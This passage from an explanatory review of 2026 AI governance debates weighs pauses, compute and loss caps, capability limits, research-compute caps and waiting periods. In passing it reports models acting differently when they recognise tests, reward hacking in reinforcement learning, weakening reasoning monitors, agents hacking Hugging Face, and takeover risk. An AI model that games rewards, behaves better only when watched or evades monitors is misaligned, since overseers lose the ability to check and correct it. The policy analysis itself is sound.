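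Christiano also suggested that governments might limit how fast effective training compute grows, partly to reduce the risk of surprises. This is a better answer to unpredictability than either a full stop or tests alone, because it keeps each increase in compute small even when a company wants a larger one. His defence of continuing always depended on the risk being low enough, so he could come to favour a pause by late 2026 without changing his view of how predictable abilities are.

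People who prefer an immediate pause reply that tests find only the dangers people know to look for, and that harm could begin inside a company before the tests are complete. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes a form of test-gated scaling in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe, and must halt development if it can't. Even if a test could always tell whether releasing a model would directly cause harm, he thinks it would be a mistake to rely on it alone, because thieves could steal the recipe for a model that the company had decided not to release. He also argues that a company that promises to stop later is less convincing to its rivals and to China than one that stops now.

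Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Suppose governments take so long to agree on a stop that developers increase compute tenfold in the meantime. In the earlier example, the chance of crossing the threshold before the stop took effect would be 33% if governments began negotiating today, and 43% if they waited for one more doubling of compute. If stopping is slow, governments would have to start negotiating well before a test reveals any danger.

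The slowness of stopping is a better argument for acting now than unpredictability alone, and the two reinforce each other. People who know where the threshold is and how long stopping takes can work out when to begin, but if they know only that stopping is slow, they have to begin early enough for the nearest plausible threshold. The argument is weaker where stopping is quick. A single company can end a training run within hours, so it can get closer to the threshold before stopping if only its own model poses the danger and its tests would reveal that danger in time.

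Westover also doubts that real tests would work nearly as well as the magic box. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would probably get approval for dangerous models. His group, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, had been more favourable to this approach three months earlier. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the group called a limit on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, its best guess at the ideal system. But it warned that such a system would need more preparation, and listed a temporary pause as a stopgap. It also wrote that companies might need plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected". The group mainly objects that nobody is ready to run such a system well, and this objection could weaken as risk assessment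 improves.

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project on pausing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to slow down but not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so using them to solve the safety problems of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models show many of the behaviours that safety researchers need to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

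He argues for slowing down now because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems. He is also alarmed by the hack of Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

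Neither reason depends much on unpredictability. His concern about hacking is a forecast of a specific danger, with a date. His concern about the speed of progress would remain even if developers could predict every new ability, because they would still need time to prepare. His answer to the 2023 proposal depends on what researchers can learn during a slowdown, which in the example above means whether *m* would fall.

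In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside tests and a limit on how quickly companies use new models to build better ones.

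Unpredictability is a bigger problem for this position than Amodei acknowledges. A company that intends to stop once it believes it can't proceed safely has to recognize the danger in time. The incident at OpenAI went on for months before anyone there noticed, and Amodei says that less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make the risks small. Amodei also leads a company whose business depends on his being right about this. His argument about authoritarian states is stronger, because it applies to any pause that other countries don't join, however unpredictable AI may be.

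The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Eli Lifland writes in its reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He thinks the United States and China probably have to slow down together, because the United States is not that far ahead. An immediate pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

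This plan would make sense even if everyone knew where the danger threshold was. It depends on how long safety research will take, how slow negotiations are, and whether China would slow down if America paused, which is perhaps the most doubtful part. Lifland also uses forecasts to compare policies. He estimates, with high uncertainty, that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Such estimates are useful only if the timing of important abilities is at least roughly predictable.

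The AI Futures Project relies on a different kind of ignorance. It doubts that anyone can yet tell whether a very capable model is safe, or that anyone will learn how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. Even a perfect forecast of capabilities would leave open how models will behave and whether safeguards will work.

A position between these two relies more directly on unpredictability. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that governments and companies should at least make sure they could stop if they had to, which he calls "building the brakes". He is less certain about when to use them, and lists dangers including a concentration of power, an advantage for authoritarian states, and the kind of jump after a pause that worries Belrose.

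Not knowing when training will need to stop is a strong reason to prepare early, because international inspections and agreements could take years to set up. Preparation is worthwhile under many guesses about where the threshold lies, and it requires giving up far less than ending frontier training today. But it is useful only if someone eventually decides to stop, and a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may get it too late.

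## What a cap would limit, and at what level

A cap on training requires a quantity to measure and a level at which developers must stop. The quantity should track the danger, be hard to distort, and give warning before a model can do harm. If the argument for a cap is that abilities emerge unpredictably, it also matters whether a dangerous one could appear below the limit.

### Training compute

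California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. This threshold determines which developers have to meet safety requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing risks, but neither law forbids larger runs. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with 38 times the compute that the training limit would allow. Sixteen H100s running at typical efficiency would need about five years to reach that limit, so inspectors could safely ignore smaller clusters.

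A compute cap relies on a forecast that nobody can build a dangerous model with less compute than the cap permits, and better training methods can make that forecast wrong. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less. These included some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure also covers post-training. According to 机器之心, Kaplan went further and wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting the pace of its research.

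"Most" still allows some very large models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the methods Anthropic has developed since then would produce an equally good model with a third of the compute. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's runs of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. For this reason, the institute's draft would also restrict research into better methods. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would offset about two years of progress at the same rate.

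Some leading models already fell below the line well before this. In March 2025, Willison (2025) published a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Developers also spend a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe, and the size of the final run doesn't include that compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

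backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a secret project would need less hardware than the treaties' designers assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days still takes about 29,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 290. A treaty can lower its limit as methods improve, but inspectors then have to find much smaller clusters.

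New abilities could still appear under a compute cap, through better methods or better elicitation of existing models. A cap is useful because it prevents very large jumps in scale, but a level that is safe this year may not be safe in three years.

### Pretraining loss

A cap on loss would automatically adjust for better pretraining methods, because a more efficient run reaches the limit with less compute. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks this makes loss a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

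Pachocki made the main proposal of this kind along with his chart of OpenAI's losses. He argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compressing text, which loss measures, regardless of how much of the research AI systems do. He expects advances at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects that models will get better at recognizing when they are being tested and that the main methods of checking their alignment will work less well.

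He proposes a series of shared limits. Developers would commit not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit. They would also set shared standards for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before first using them.

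This proposal suits unforeseen abilities better than most, because developers can stop at a chosen loss without naming the ability they are worried about. They still need a forecast to choose the level. Pachocki's range is extrapolated from one company's models and one set of code. If a dangerous ability appears at a loss of 0.71, a limit of 0.70 comes too late. At its recent pace, OpenAI could reach 0.70 in about ten weeks, so there is little time to refine the estimate.

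Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen and colleagues list:

1. It is difficult to compare losses between companies.
2. A loss value is not tied to any test result that developers could act on.
3. Loss doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that a model could reach.

Larsen and colleagues see the second and fourth mostly as problems for deciding when to slow down. They don't worry much about either, because they think developers should slow down now.

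The first is mostly a technical problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers its loss per token, so a shared limit per token would stop Anthropic much sooner. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a simple correction, which converts the loss of model B to the tokens of model A:

adjusted loss = loss of B × (number of B's tokens / number of A's tokens)

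Suppose A divides a text into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.75 per token, while B divides it into 1,300 and has a loss of 0.60. Adjusted for its extra tokens, B's loss is 0.78, so A is the better predictor. The correction works only if both companies measure the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily provide a shared text, though it would have to keep the text out of every company's training data. People at OpenAI told Davidmanheim that they had not meant a specific rule and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. He replies that one company's good intentions don't oblige its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting.

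#### Progress that loss does not measure

Kaplan supports shared measures for slowing down and wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks to a limit on loss. The first, according to 机器之心, is that such a limit ignores reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

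Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even more capable systems without breaking the limit. If so, the ability that worries them most could appear with no change in loss. They therefore want other limits as well, but still support the proposal as long as companies don't use it as an excuse to avoid those other limits.

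#### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's second criticism is that companies could easily distort the measurement. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Each of these can raise the loss without making the finished model less useful. Because customers don't pay for a low loss, the company would give up almost nothing.

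Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite. There are subtler versions, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong (2026)* proves that a more confident model has a lower loss only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions:

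| | Share of answers that are right | Probability it gives its own answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Model B | 80% | 95% | 0.64 |

A limit of 0.60 would forbid Model A and allow Model B, although B is right more often. A company could therefore stay within a limit by making its base model overconfident, then correct the overconfidence in post-training.

Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks it would be easy to raise the loss without much harm to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to distort. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a short round of extra training to recover anything the company had hidden. That should catch obvious cheating, but it works less well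 when a company has a legitimate reason to change its training objective, for example to predict several tokens at once, and the loss rises as a side effect. Pachocki did not say who would decide such cases, and unless someone does, the limit depends on companies acting in good faith.

#### Whether the limit makes training riskier

Kaplan's third criticism is that a loss limit would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and that this kind of training is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in one can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended. Companies could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

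As evidence, he gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which he expects a loss limit to change. It therefore gives some support to the idea that better base models are easier to align, but little evidence that a limit would make things worse.

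OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models could, but he answers that monitoring models improve as well. Nobody has compared the two risks directly. A useful experiment would be to give a small and a large base model enough reinforcement learning to reach equal capability, then audit both.

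#### Progress that builds up behind the limit

Stein-Perlman's main objection is that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit stopped them from using these in a larger run. If China stole the methods, or if a company broke the agreement, progress could suddenly jump. Belrose worried about a similar jump after a pause, caused by unused chips rather than unused ideas. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to go past the limit.

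Larsen and colleagues agree that unused methods are a serious problem, but point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates a similar one. A later jump in capabilities makes a cap harmful overall only if the jump does more harm than the delay did good. They would be much more enthusiastic about a cap that also limited research into better pretraining. Davidmanheim would go further and stop all training until rules are agreed.

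### Measured capability

A cap could directly limit what models can do, as measured by a capability index or tests for particular dangers. It would cover gains that don't show up in loss, such as the acceleration in Epoch AI's index in 2024, when the loss of OpenAI's models was hardly changing.

The drawback of capping test scores is that they come later than loss measurements. Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining and stop when they get close to a limit, but they can't know a model's final score until they have finished post-training, built suitable tools around the model and run the tests. By then the model may be over the limit and already in use inside the company.

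Staying under the limit therefore requires a forecast and a margin for error. A developer that had expected Anthropic's earlier trend to continue and left a five-point margin on the index would have broken the limit with Claude Mythos Preview. A ten-point margin might have been enough, but at 14 points a year it would mean giving up more than eight months of progress, and companies would be under pressure to shrink the margin.

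A dangerous skill could also appear before a model reaches an index limit, because weakness in one area can offset strength in another. Separate tests for hacking, biology and AI research would help, but only with dangers that somebody has already identified. Kinniment and colleagues report that even the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so a legal limit might depend on imprecise measurements.

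Kaplan thinks companies would find it harder to distort an index than a loss. To get a lower score, they would have to make their product worse and lose customers, or misreport it, which auditors could detect. This argument is fairly convincing for public models but weaker for models a company keeps for its own research, because there are no customers to lose and the company can choose which abilities to show. Those internal models matter most if the danger is AI speeding up its own development.

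Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test such models. The evaluators would need good access, and the public would still depend on what the company let them publish. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, but such redactions also keep other outsiders from checking a judgment about whether a model is over a limit.

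On November 30, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a metric. Four days later, Kaplan proposed several metrics. He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much people oversee it.

### Compute for research

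Some proposals would limit the effort that goes into improving AI. The best developed is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would let each AI company use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research from January 2027. Capabilities research includes training more capable models, experimenting with algorithms and data, preparing training data, and running AI agents that help with any of this. Companies could use the rest of their compute to serve customers, monitor for misuse, or do safety research that doesn't also make models more capable.

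Their illustration starts with a company that spends most of its compute on capabilities research, then moves much of it elsewhere:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The "after" column shows a cap somewhat looser than 15%. A small remainder is customer use that feeds back into training and counts towards the cap.

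To enforce the cap, a company would record every job on its chips, including who ran it, which data it used and how many hours it took. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check everything.

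Deciding which work counts as capabilities research is the hardest part. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) says a definition should slow progress when companies obey it, still work when they relabel projects to get around it, and be simple enough that experts mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting all of a company's work as capabilities research would meet all three conditions but leave no compute for safety research or for customers. The paper's more detailed definition therefore errs towards counting too much, and largely excludes work that needs little compute.

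On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that the basic system would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that additional checks could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, which is still far less than the 64% in the example. Companies have begun to publish some of the necessary data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, the share of its research that AI does, and how well people oversee its agents.

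#### How much the cap would slow progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a rapidly increasing pace. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

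A formula discussed by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough check on the size of the effect:

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company cut its research compute from 64% to 15% of the total and nothing else changed, including the amount of work done by people and AI, progress would continue at about 52% of its former speed. The cap would also reduce the number of AI agents doing research, so progress should slow further. METR estimates that 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half, because growth in research compute explains part of the acceleration. If he is right, a limit on that compute would address one of the main causes.

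But a percentage cap allows more compute as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, after about two years 15% of it would be as much compute as 64% is today. The company would still progress more slowly than without the cap, but faster than the first year's figures suggest.

Where the freed compute goes also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Taking compute from customers for early safety research lowers this to 51% without delaying any new capability. When the starting risk is 25%, the same change lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

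These results depend on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows, and on the model's limit on how long new capabilities can be delayed. They aren't evidence against a much longer slowdown. They suggest that Larsen and Dean's example gives too much of the freed compute to customers, whose share rises by 32 percentage points, compared with 7 for other research.

A research cap assumes only that less research means slower progress, which is a much safer assumption than any about which abilities appear at which scale. But it doesn't limit how far any one model can advance. A company could save up its allowance and use most of it on a single large training run, and that model could still have abilities nobody expected. To keep each advance small, regulators would have to combine the cap with a limit on individual runs.

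### Waiting periods and Anthropic's delay

A waiting period lets a company train a new model but stops it from using the model for capabilities research for a set time. Amodei proposes a legally required period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier.

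Lifland estimates how much each version would delay two milestones if companies applied it to every improvement, starting in January 2027 for the longer one:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. The second delay is longer than the first because the company has to wait for each better model, and the waits add up. The 15% cap on research compute seems to slow progress considerably more, at least over the first year.

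*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, compares compute caps with waiting periods and with a freeze, which would ban the use of any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research. Lifland and Dean judge compute caps to be about as good as the other two, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting period or freeze would have more effect in the long run. Both kinds of limit need auditors because a company could secretly run the new model on chips that nobody was monitoring, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

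A waiting period doesn't require a forecast of what a model will be able to do, but it does require tests that can reveal the model's abilities before the wait ends. In fourteen days, METR could do little more than measure one time horizon. A study as long as its assessment of research at Anthropic would fit only near the upper end of the 60 to 90 days. The wait would give people time to notice an unforeseen ability before the new model helped to build its successor. It would not stop the ability from appearing or prevent an accident during testing like the hack of Hugging Face.

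Anthropic has also delayed training itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company moved pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and says no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

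Lifland estimates from his model that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the model it eventually trains can benefit from six more weeks of progress on methods. The training run may also be large. Nesov guesses it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 times the threshold in the California and New York laws.

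The delay does little to slow AI progress, but it may make the next model safer if the security work succeeds. Stronger protection against theft is useful whatever abilities the model develops. Anthropic made starting conditional on its own readiness, which it can assess before training, and says it will wait longer if necessary. Outsiders can't easily check whether the company has met its new standard, and a rival that starts in November has no reason to wait for Anthropic.
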